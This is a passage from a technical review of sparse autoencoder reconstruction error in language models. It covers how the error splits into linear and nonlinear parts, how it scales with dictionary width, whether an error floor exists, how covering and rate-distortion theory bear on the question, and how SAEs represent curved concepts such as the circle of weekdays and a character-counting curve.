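$$h-\hat h=(Mh+c)+r(h).$$

Linear regression fits the matrix M and offset c. The bracketed part is the linear error, and the remainder r(h) is the nonlinear error. The idea behind the split is that if the dictionary lacks an atom for some feature, the error contains that feature's direction, and a linear function of the activation can partly recover it. Linear error should therefore shrink as the dictionary grows and represents more features.

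They used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the regression on 150,000 and testing it on the rest. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector's coordinates, depending on the SAE, and less for wider dictionaries. A linear function of the activation predicted the error's size better than its direction, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Wider SAEs also tended to have their largest errors on the same tokens as narrower ones, so some activations seem to be hard to reconstruct at every width tested.

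At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed sparsity, so nearly all of the drop in total error came from the linear part. At four other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but those layers have few SAEs, so the trend is uncertain.

For layer 20 of the 9B model, Engels and colleagues also fitted the total error of SAEs with about 60 active latents. Shi and colleagues give the result as

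$$0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

By this formula, the floor makes up about 60% of the error at 16,384 atoms and 85% at a million. The fitted floor is higher than the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain even with a very large dictionary. But the fit uses the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were not trained equally, so the true floor may be lower.

Several tests suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind, though the differences are modest. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The latents of the SAE trained on the nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These results fit the view that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that the original SAE had not yet learned.

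The split between linear and nonlinear error doesn't measure how much of the error curvature causes. Suppose the activations lie on a parabola and an SAE reconstructs only the horizontal coordinate. The whole error comes from the bend, but it equals the activation's vertical coordinate, so the regression predicts it perfectly and it counts as linear. Nonlinear error can also arise without curvature. Suppose every feature is a straight direction, but a threshold switches off a latent whenever its feature is weak. The error is then present for weak values and absent for strong ones, and no linear function matches that pattern.

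Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. First, they kept each dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best latents on each input. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so the encoder's selection of latents is probably not the main source of nonlinear error. Second, they tried to predict the errors at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. The reconstructions predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and at most about 10% of the total. This was an improvement on the first method, but most of the nonlinear error remained.

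### How much the errors harm the model

A small squared error is only useful if the network still works with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this in GPT-2 small by replacing activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in directions to which the model's output was unusually sensitive.

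Later work that year traced much of the gap to the use of a random direction as the comparison, since moving in a random direction disturbs the model very little. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found further evidence that moving towards another real activation affects the model more than moving in a random direction.

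Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced Gurnee's result and repeated the test with more realistic disturbances, based on the activations' covariance or on other real activations. The effects of these disturbances were generally much closer to that of the SAE errors, and at layer 6 one nearly matched it. The results varied considerably between layers, so the choice of disturbance explains most of Gurnee's finding, but not all of it.

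Even ordinary errors noticeably degrade the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, its language-modelling loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Engels and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear errors both harmed predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the part of the error that a wider dictionary fails to remove also makes predictions worse.

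### The scaling law in 2026

The 2024 formula is still the usual starting point. Zaher and colleagues extended it from one layer to all 68 layers of the two Gemma models and found that the exponent varies considerably with depth. The meaning of the error floor remains unsettled. Shi and colleagues stress that it is an extrapolation beyond the dictionary widths anyone has measured, not a proven limit. They add that a curved feature may need more atoms for a finer approximation, but curvature alone does not establish a floor above zero.

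A newer problem concerns the error measure. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied networks in which a few activations have enormous values in a few coordinates. These values can concentrate most of a layer's variance along a single straight direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

$$\text{reported error}\approx(1-w)\times\text{error on everything else}.$$

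In Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The distortion is milder in Gemma 2, where the dominant direction accounted for 78% of the variance at the middle layer of the 2B model and 70% in the 9B model. By the formula, the error outside that direction is about 4.6 times the reported error in the 2B model and 3.3 times in the 9B model.

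Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE, then adding it back afterwards, reduced the error on everything else by 34% in Qwen and by 5% or less in the other models tested. The massive activations therefore don't cause most of this error.

The distortion affects comparisons of floors between layers more than comparisons of exponents. If an SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly at every width, the factor 1 − w lowers the whole error curve, including its floor, but leaves the exponent unchanged. Two layers could then have different floors only because their dominant directions hold different shares of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs of only one width for each model, so they did not test this directly. The problem is probably smaller in the Gemma Scope study, because Lieberum and colleagues left out the special token at the start of each text during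 training, and Zaher and colleagues discarded extreme activations when they measured the error. How much smaller depends on the network, since leaving out the first token cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%.

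## Why should dimension and curvature make activations harder to approximate?

Gao and colleagues' scaling law describes how an SAE's error falls as its dictionary grows, but doesn't explain why it falls at a particular rate. One explanation comes from older results on how well a limited number of simple pieces can cover a surface. In those results, the error depends on the surface's intrinsic dimension and, if the pieces are flat, on its curvature too.

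### Covering a surface with points

Suppose we place n points evenly along a curve of length 1 and replace every activation on the curve with the nearest point. The points are 1/n apart, so doubling their number halves the typical error. On a square, n points form a grid with √n points along each side, so halving the spacing takes four times as many. On a d-dimensional surface, the spacing shrinks as n^(−1/d), and the squared error shrinks as the square of that:

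$$\text{error}\propto n^{-2/d}.$$

*Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) applies this rate to k-means, which places n points to minimise the average squared distance from the data to the nearest point. Neither curvature nor the ambient dimension affects the rate, which holds even in a space with infinitely many coordinates. The constant in front of n^(−2/d) grows only in proportion to d, so a high d increases the error almost entirely through the exponent.

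Canas and colleagues point out that the n points form a dictionary with the sparsest possible code, because each activation uses only one of them. An SAE with k = 1 is similar, except that it can also scale its one active atom.

### Covering it with flat patches

The k-flats algorithm uses n flat d-dimensional planes instead of n points, and replaces each activation with the closest position on any plane. Since the gap between a surface and its tangent plane grows with the square of the distance, the squared error depends on the fourth power of the spacing. For a surface with only one perpendicular direction, Canas and colleagues prove that with many planes the error is at most about

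$$C_d\,\kappa_{\text{tot}}^{4/d}\,n^{-4/d},\qquad \kappa_{\text{tot}}=\int|\kappa_1\kappa_2\cdots\kappa_d|^{1/2}.$$

Here C_d depends only on the dimension, κ₁ to κ_d are the principal curvatures, and the integral runs over the whole surface. A similar bound, with the same power of n, holds for surfaces in spaces of any dimension. Because the bound adds up curvature over the surface instead of taking its maximum, a small region that bends very sharply raises the bound only slightly.

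If every principal curvature doubles while the area stays the same, the bound quadruples, whatever the dimension. Returning the bound to its original value takes 4 times as many planes when d = 4 and 1,024 times as many when d = 20.

The widest Gemma Scope SAEs have 64 times as many atoms as the narrowest. If each atom were a separate piece, this increase would leave the following share of the original error:

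| Intrinsic dimension | Error left, points | Error left, flat patches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 66% | 44% |

These rates assume that every piece is small compared with the surface, which is hard to achieve in 20 dimensions. A 20-dimensional grid of a million points has only two points along each direction, because 2²⁰ is about a million. No real dictionary could cover such a surface finely with separate pieces, so the figures for d = 20 are rough guides at best.

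The error falls faster than n^(−4/d) if one of the principal curvatures is zero everywhere, because the product in the integral is then zero. On a cylinder, for example, each flat patch can be a strip running the full length, so the patches only need to be narrow in the direction around the cylinder, and the error falls as n^(−4) instead of n^(−2). For flat patches, the relevant dimension is therefore the number of directions in which the surface curves. If a 20-dimensional surface curves in only four directions, its error could fall as fast as a four-dimensional surface's, but TwoNN would still estimate its dimension as about 20.

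### The cost in bits

Information theory leads to the same dependence on dimension. The rate–distortion function R(ε) is the smallest average number of bits that can describe a random quantity with a mean squared error of at most ε. For a Gaussian variable with variance σ², *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes* (2017) gives the standard formula, which in bits is

$$R(\varepsilon)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

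Halving the typical error divides ε by four and so costs one more bit. With d independent coordinates, halving the error of each one costs d bits. The rate–distortion dimension turns this cost into a definition:

$$\dim_R=2\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{R(\varepsilon)}{-\log_2\varepsilon}.$$

*Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) cites a 1994 proof by Kawabata and Dembo that this equals the information dimension, which measures how fast a quantity's entropy grows as we round it more finely. The theory also extends to curved surfaces. *Rate-Distortion Theory for General Sets and Measures* (2018) derives lower bounds on R for data on manifolds and fractals.

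At d = 20, halving the error of every coordinate takes about 20 more bits. This agrees with the covering argument, where halving the spacing takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many points. The definition doesn't include curvature because any smooth surface looks flat at a small enough scale. Curvature still matters for SAEs because their latents are real numbers and NMSE doesn't penalise precision. An SAE can therefore specify a position within a flat patch exactly, so the only error left comes from curvature.

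By this standard, SAEs use their extra atoms very inefficiently. Making a dictionary 64 times as wide adds 6 bits to the label of each active atom, or 300 bits for 50 active atoms. With 300 extra bits, an ideal code for a 20-dimensional cloud could halve the typical error 15 times. By Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, the same widening reduces even the squared error by only about a third, from 0.48 to 0.33.

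### From surfaces to the loss of a whole network

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, use the covering argument to explain why larger neural networks perform better. They suppose that a network maps its inputs to a d-dimensional surface and uses its parameters to divide that surface into small regions. Networks built from ReLU units compute functions that are linear within each region, so their squared error should fall at the flat-patch rate:

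$$L(N)\propto N^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx\frac4d.$$

N is the number of parameters in the whole network, not the number of atoms in a dictionary. The exponent should be the same for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, although this loss approaches the entropy of the data instead of zero. Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower limit on α, because the loss may fall faster as N grows if the function being learned is unusually simple.

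To test the theory, they trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 input variables. They estimated d from 12,000 activations in each student's last hidden layer, mainly with TwoNN. The measured dimension was close to 4/α for both squared error and cross-entropy. In another test with d ≈ 7, they raised the difference between outputs to the p-th power instead of squaring it, and α followed the predicted 2p/d.

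The prediction also worked fairly well for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. On three other image datasets, the power laws themselves were less clear.

Language models fit the 4/d prediction much less well. Their loss falls with an exponent of about 0.076, which implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the smallest GPT-2. The exponent is consistent with 4/d as a lower limit, but is well above it. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the residual stream adds different surfaces together.

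The comparison also depends heavily on the sample. Their figure of more than 90 came from the last tokens of 10,000 separate sequences, but using all 1,024 tokens of a single passage gave only about 7. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports a peak of 19 for the smallest GPT-2, using tokens from running text. With d = 19, the exponent should be at least 0.21, almost three times the observed value, so the observed value would fall below even the theory's lower limit. Researchers can't derive a firm prediction for language models from the theory until they agree on which sample defines the surface.

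*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the account to the amount of training data, linking the exponents for both data and parameters to intrinsic dimension when finite resolution limits the network. Merging image classes into broader ones didn't change the data exponent, which suggests that it depends more on the images than on the labels. In linear models, however, the exponent is also closely related to how quickly a spectrum of variances declines. Linear spread could therefore predict scaling as well as intrinsic dimension does, a possibility that Schulte and Rügamer's results also raise.

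### When the surface is made of separate parts

In the test most relevant to SAEs, Sharma and Kaplan (2022) built teacher networks whose output is a sum of functions, each with its own group of inputs (*Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, the journal version of the same work). A student network can learn each function separately, so the largest group should determine the scaling exponent, even though the measured dimension reflects all the groups together.

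| Sizes of the input groups | Measured dimension | 4/α |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 and 6 | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The values of 4/α are close to the size of the largest group, as predicted. If the activations in a language model are sums of separate concepts, an SAE should have the same advantage. In the earlier example, activations are sums of ten concepts, each on its own circle. Their intrinsic dimension is 10, so covering them with points would give an exponent of 0.2, and 64 times as many points would leave 44% of the error. But an SAE can use a tenth of its dictionary for each circle and approximate each activation with one atom per circle. This gives an exponent of 2, so 64 times as many atoms would leave 0.02% of the error.

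With two active atoms per circle, four atoms are enough to reach every position in a circle's plane, so a dictionary of 40 atoms with k = 20 reconstructs all ten circles exactly. Bhalla and colleagues draw the same distinction for concept manifolds, where the linear dimension determines how many atoms it takes to span the space containing the manifold, and the intrinsic dimension determines how many it takes to cover the manifold piece by piece.

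A high measured dimension therefore predicts slow scaling only if the activations don't separate into simpler parts, or if the SAE fails to find those parts.

### Atoms are not patches

If the network theory applied directly to SAEs, Gao and colleagues' exponent of 0.181 would imply an intrinsic dimension of 4/α = 22, which is within the range of 15 to 26 that Zaher and colleagues measured at six Gemma layers. This agreement may well be a coincidence, because the exponent comes from GPT-4 rather than Gemma, and an SAE atom has a different function from a network parameter.

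Gao and colleagues' experiment with random Gaussian vectors shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Covering a 768-dimensional cloud with points gives an exponent of 2/768, or about 0.003, but their SAEs reached about 0.04. The SAEs scaled faster because they combined atoms. Choosing 32 atoms out of n gives roughly n³² possible combinations, up to a constant factor, and each combination spans its own flat 32-dimensional space. If every one of these spaces were equally useful, a volume calculation gives an exponent of

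$$\frac{2\times32}{768-32}\approx0.087.$$

The measured exponent lies between the two figures. An SAE can't reach the upper figure because its combinations share atoms, so moving one atom to improve one combination also changes many others. Sharma and Kaplan make a similar point about ReLU networks, which can have far more linear regions than parameters but can't adjust each region independently. Covering theory gives good reason to expect slower scaling at higher dimensions, but no formula for an SAE's exponent.

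### The argument for a floor

None of the covering results has a floor. Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature can create one. Their argument starts from the fact that any combination of k atoms lies in a flat space of at most k dimensions. Near a point h₀, a smooth d-dimensional surface has the form

$$h(u)\approx h_0+\sum_i u_i\,t_i+\frac12\sum_{i,j}u_iu_j\,b_{ij}.$$

The vectors t_i are the d tangent directions, and the numbers u_i are the distances moved along them. The vectors b_ij describe the bending. Since b_ij and b_ji are the same, there are at most d(d+1)/2 different ones. A single flat space that captures both the tangent directions and the bending may therefore need up to

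$$d+\frac{d(d+1)}2$$

dimensions. The next table compares this number with two sparsity levels: k = 32, which Zaher and colleagues used to test the argument on artificial surfaces, and k = 50, their standard value for Gemma.

| Intrinsic dimension | Directions needed, at most | k = 32 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | enough | enough |
| 7 | 35 | may be too few | enough |
| 15 | 135 | may be too few | may be too few |
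| 26 | 377 | may be too few | may be too few |

The Gemma layers for which Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor have intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26, so 50 active atoms could be far too few. They conclude in an appendix that the part of the bend outside the flat space leaves an error that doesn't vanish even as the number of atoms goes to infinity.

The table gives the maximum number of directions, and a surface may need far fewer. For example, a 26-dimensional sphere bends only towards its centre, so it needs 27 directions instead of 377, and 50 active atoms could reconstruct it exactly. Neither curvature measure for Gemma counts the directions the activations bend into.

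### Does the error survive unlimited atoms?

The error from curvature need not be permanent, because the size of the neighbourhood is not fixed. Part of the bend lies outside any one flat space, but that part shrinks as the activation gets closer to the point where the flat space touches the surface. More atoms allow more flat spaces, so each one can cover a smaller neighbourhood.

Consider a circle of radius 1 and an approximation that uses N evenly spaced tangent lines. Every line misses the bend, however many there are. But each line has to cover only a distance of π/N on either side of its point of contact, so the mean squared error is about

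$$\frac{(\pi/N)^4}{20}\approx\frac{4.9}{N^4}.$$

With 8 lines the error is about 0.001, and with 16 it is about 0.00007. It approaches zero even though no line ever curves.

An ordinary TopK SAE can also reach zero error on a bounded surface, as long as the surface stays away from the origin. Spread the points a₁ to a_n over the surface and choose the encoder's weights so that latent i has the value

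$$a_i\cdot h-\tfrac12\|a_i\|^2=\tfrac12\left(\|h\|^2-\|h-a_i\|^2\right).$$

The k largest latents then belong to the k points nearest to h. Each latent is about half the squared length of its a_i, so we can scale the decoder's atoms to make the output roughly the average of those k points. As the dictionary grows, all k points move closer to h and the error goes to zero. This works at every sparsity, including k = 1, and for any curvature. Curvature alone therefore doesn't create an error that remains however large the dictionary is, although a dictionary built this way would be useless for interpretation.

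The error can still decline extremely slowly. At the flat-patch rate, reducing it to a tenth takes 10 times as many patches when d = 4, 100,000 times as many when d = 20, and about 3 million times as many when d = 26. Gemma Scope's largest dictionary is only 64 times the size of its smallest, and over that range such a slow decline could easily be mistaken for a floor.

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Zaher and colleagues call the error due to curvature "irreducible" and write that every sparse linear approximation "must" have it. In the abstract of the later paper, they drop "irreducible" and change "must" to "can". They claim even less in its conclusion, where they describe an error that grows with curvature and that wider dictionaries reduce only slowly over the range of widths they can train. They leave open what happens in real models in the limit of infinite width. This weaker claim is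 consistent with the covering results, but the appendix still contains the stronger claim.

Covering theory also predicts that higher dimension should make the error fall more slowly as the dictionary grows, while higher curvature should raise the error by about the same factor at every dictionary size. Two layers with the same dimension but different curvature would then have parallel error curves on a logarithmic plot, and the more curved layer would have the larger error at any dictionary size we could train.

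### What could create a real floor

Noise is the simplest candidate explanation for the error floor. Suppose that activations lie near a 20-dimensional surface and that noise spreads evenly over all 2,304 coordinates of Gemma 2 2B. About 99% of the noise then points away from the surface. If noise makes up 10% of an activation's squared length, an SAE that finds the nearest point on the surface still has an NMSE of about 0.1. More atoms could in principle cover the noise as well, but if each atom covered only a single point, 64 times as many would reduce that part of the error by only 0.4%. Combining atoms would reduce it faster, as it did for Gaussian vectors, but still slowly enough to look like a floor.

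*A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) studies the related problem of recovering a clean point from a noisy one. Projecting the noisy point onto the surface removes the noise perpendicular to the surface and leaves only the noise along it, which is negligible when the ambient dimension is much larger than the intrinsic dimension. SAEs don't get this benefit, because NMSE compares their output with the noisy activation.

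Thin directions could have the same effect as noise. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that data may be shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in others. A dictionary would first reduce the error in the wide directions. Most of the remaining error would then come from the many thin ones, and it would fall more slowly.

The encoder can create a floor in the strict sense. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent switches on when a linear function of the activation exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activations lie on two circles with the same centre and radii of 1 and 2, with half spread evenly around each. Any latent that is active at a point on the inner circle is also active on at least a third of the outer circle, which is a sixth of all the activations. If the SAE averages one active latent per activation, at most six latents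 can switch on anywhere on the inner circle, however wide the dictionary is. TopK avoids this limit because it keeps only the latents with the largest pre-activations, so a nearby atom can displace a distant one.

The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so this limit could apply to them. It may be weak in practice, because a flat boundary can isolate a small group of activations much more easily in thousands of dimensions than in two. Engels and colleagues also gained little when they replaced the encoder with a slower search. But they kept dictionaries that had been trained with the original encoder, and training a dictionary with a better encoder might help more.

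Finally, when training data is limited, enlarging the dictionary can stop reducing the error on new points, or even increase it. Canas and colleagues give an extreme example with only two training points on a 100-dimensional sphere of radius 1. A single mean halfway between the two points has an expected squared error of about 1.5 on new points, while two means, one at each training point, have an error of about 2. In their simulations on a 19-dimensional sphere, the error on new points fell and then rose as they added means, unless the training set was large.

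SAEs train on billions of tokens, so this kind of overfitting is less of a concern than stopping too early, which probably happened with the widest Gemma Scope SAEs. Training them for longer would show how much of the apparent floor comes from stopping early.

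## What does a sparse autoencoder do with one concept that lies on a curve?

An SAE can reconstruct a circle exactly with four atoms, or with almost the same error using hundreds of atoms that are each active on a short arc. The four-atom solution leaves the rest of the dictionary free for other concepts. The solution that training tends to produce therefore affects how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows and how easy the dictionary is to interpret.

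### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need more than one direction. They grouped SAE atoms by how closely their directions agreed, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three groups arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. An automatic test for features that don't split into simpler parts ranked all three groups among the top 28 of 1,000. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

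To find out whether models use these circles, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 125, but Llama answered only 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Mistral 31. They then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's.

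So the circle alone contains enough information for the model to identify the day it was given. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because replacing the rest of the activation with its average also removes any other information about the day. A model can also have circles and make little use of them. GPT-2 has clear circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions.

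Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out these answers by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle. For six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually gave the sum and never a month, though it sometimes gave 114 instead of 14. The addition happens at layer 18 on the last token, but a circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear on that token until layers 22 to 25.

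The circle of days may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that positions between days encode the time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. However, clock times shifted the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

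Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week are seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. If they are right, an SAE with one atom per day has arguably found the correct decomposition, even though it splits the circle into separate pieces. They tested only this concept, and they point out that a concept with discrete values is especially likely to look discrete. A continuous concept such as colour or temperature could well behave differently.

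### A counting curve, and why it bends

In text with a fixed line width, a model can predict line breaks only if it tracks how many characters are in the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, but it takes six directions to capture 95% of the variance. Replacing only those six coordinates with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. Removing the six directions substantially harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

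Storing the count on a curve keeps all the activations similar in length while still letting the model tell neighbouring counts apart. If the model used 150 evenly spaced positions along one direction instead, the largest activation would have to be far longer than the smallest, and the normalisation steps in a transformer remove most differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep the counts distinct but would take 150 dimensions, more than the curve needs.

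Gurnee and colleagues show why fitting a curve into fewer dimensions produces ripples. They started with points on a circle in 150 dimensions, each similar to its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, and kept only the best five dimensions. As two points moved apart, their similarity then alternated between negative and positive. Distinguishing neighbours more finely requires a more sharply bent curve. The bending also lets attention heads rotate the curve to align it with a similar one for the line width, which is how the model detects that the end of a line is near. An SAE that smoothed out the bends would lose information that the model uses.

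The sparse dictionary in this study has 10 million latents, and ten of them cover the counting curve in overlapping sections. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and the ten together reproduce the 150 averages closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. Ten latents is efficient for a curve that needs six directions, but the researchers still describe the many pieces and interactions in such dictionaries as a "complexity tax" on the interpretation.

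Most known concept manifolds are curves like this one, but *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a two-dimensional manifold in Mistral Large 2, where the positions of stars and constellations form a sphere.

### Finer tiles or rarer concepts

An SAE has a limited number of atoms, so those that tile a common concept are not available for rarer ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out the best way to divide them. They adapt a model that Ari Brill proposed in 2024 for the scaling of whole networks. It assumes that each atom serves a single concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over concepts:

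$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(m_i),\qquad \sum_i m_i=n.$$

Here p_i is the share of inputs that contain concept i, m_i is the number of atoms it receives, and L_i is the squared error on that concept plus a penalty for active latents.

Suppose first that every concept is a fixed vector, either present or absent. One atom is enough for each, so the best SAE learns the n most common concepts. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i to the power −(1 + α_f), the loss from the missing concepts is proportional to n to the power −α_f. (The subscript distinguishes α_f from the width exponent α.)

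Manifolds change the calculation because a second or a hundredth atom on the same concept still helps. Let the loss on each concept be m to the power −β. At the best allocation, one more atom must reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes, so

$$p_i\,\beta\,m_i^{-(1+\beta)}=\text{constant},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m_i\propto i^{-\gamma},\quad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha_f}{1+\beta}.$$

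If β is greater than α_f, then γ is less than 1, and the sum of i^(−γ) grows without limit as more concepts are included. As n grows, the common concepts use a shrinking share of the atoms, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to n, and the loss falls as n^(−α_f), as it did for fixed vectors.

If β is less than α_f, the sum converges, so the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the atoms however large the dictionary gets. The allocation m_i is roughly n times i^(−γ), which drops below one atom at i = n^(1/γ). Therefore

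$$\text{concepts found}\propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha_f)},\qquad \text{loss}\propto n^{-\beta}.$$

With α_f = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common concept takes up about a third of the atoms. Making the dictionary 64 times as wide multiplies the number of concepts found by only about 18.

In this model, the shape of the concepts sets the SAE's width exponent only if β is less than α_f. Otherwise the exponent depends on how common the concepts are, so two layers with very different geometry could have the same exponent.

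A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α_f = 0.5 in which only the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept needed just one atom. With β far below α_f, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, so about 97% of its atoms went to the manifold. The balancing rule explains the size of the effect. One more atom on the manifold reduces the loss in proportion to βm^(−(1+β)), and an atom for the D-th concept reduces it in proportion to D^(−1.5). Setting the two equal gives

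$$D=\left(\frac{m^{1+\beta}}{\beta}\right)^{2/3},$$

which is about 3 million for β = 0.05 and m close to 100 million.

### Does tiling go on for long enough to matter?

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes, one at a time, to see how small β might be. On a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents. Four atoms along the axes already reconstruct the circle, so part of the gain must come from the sparsity penalty. With those four atoms, the latents for a point at angle θ add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 1.27, while an atom pointing straight at the activation reconstructs it with a latent of only 1. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β at roughly 0.05.

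Tiling stopped much earlier when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2. With both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per linear dimension, one for each end of each axis. A likely reason is that each latent switches on at a flat boundary. As with the two circles that share a centre, a boundary that cuts off a small patch of the short activations includes a much wider patch of the long ones.

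The activations for real concepts seem to vary in their distance from the centre of the curve. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as closer to cones because the radius reflects intensity. Gupta and colleagues found that activations for sentences that could refer to either of two days are 21 to 27% closer to the centre than those for sentences that clearly refer to one. Michaud and colleagues regard this radial variation as probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't harm SAE scaling, but they leave open whether manifolds harm scaling in real SAEs.

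Their estimates of α_f don't settle the question. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the frequency of the i-th most active latent fell as i^−0.57 in one and i^−0.74 in the other, from which they estimate α_f at about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model, frequencies fall as i^−(1 + α_f), so if each latent stood for one concept, these exponents would make α_f negative. Tiling also distorts the measurement, because it divides one common concept among many rarer latents.

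Their check for crowded atoms is more informative. If thousands of atoms tiled one simple manifold, each would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Few atoms had such a neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of the 2B model. One SAE had a small cluster of atoms that did, but each one's near-duplicate was a latent that never activated. Extreme tiling of low-dimensional concepts therefore looks unlikely there, though this check would not detect milder tiling.

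### Capture, tiling and dilution

In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small group of atoms spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same group is active at every point on it. In the cleanest form of tiling, which they call shattering, each atom is active on its own stretch of the manifold and hardly ever together with the others. Dilution is a mixture of capture and tiling, in which several redundant atoms are active at each point and the set of active atoms changes gradually along the manifold.

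They prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Let the manifold have linear dimension q, and let μ be the largest overlap between any two atoms, measured by the absolute cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that q of the atoms span exactly the manifold's subspace, that the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most λ, and that

$$\mu<\frac{1}{2q-1}.$$

Those q atoms alone then reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ. No two atoms in the dictionary may overlap by more than 1/3 for a circle, or by more than 1/11 for a curve that needs six directions, like the counting curve.

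These conditions exclude the difficult cases, including a dictionary that tiles even one circle with seven evenly spaced atoms, because neighbouring atoms overlap by 0.62. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with a slower step-by-step search that can use negative coefficients. Latents in a ReLU SAE can't be negative, so the SAE needs at least three atoms for a circle around the origin, while the search needs two. The theorem shows that capture is possible with a suitable dictionary, but not that training will find one.

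To test what SAEs learn in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 artificial manifolds from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres and helices, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on data points that were each a sum of four manifolds, varying the number of active latents, k, from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the manifolds best at intermediate values of k, since too few active latents shattered the manifolds and too many diluted them. The exact optimum is less clear, because small groups of atoms reconstructed single manifolds best near k = 4 but stood out most clearly at about 8 to 16. The higher range is closer to what full capture should need, because four of these shapes have about ten linear dimensions in total.

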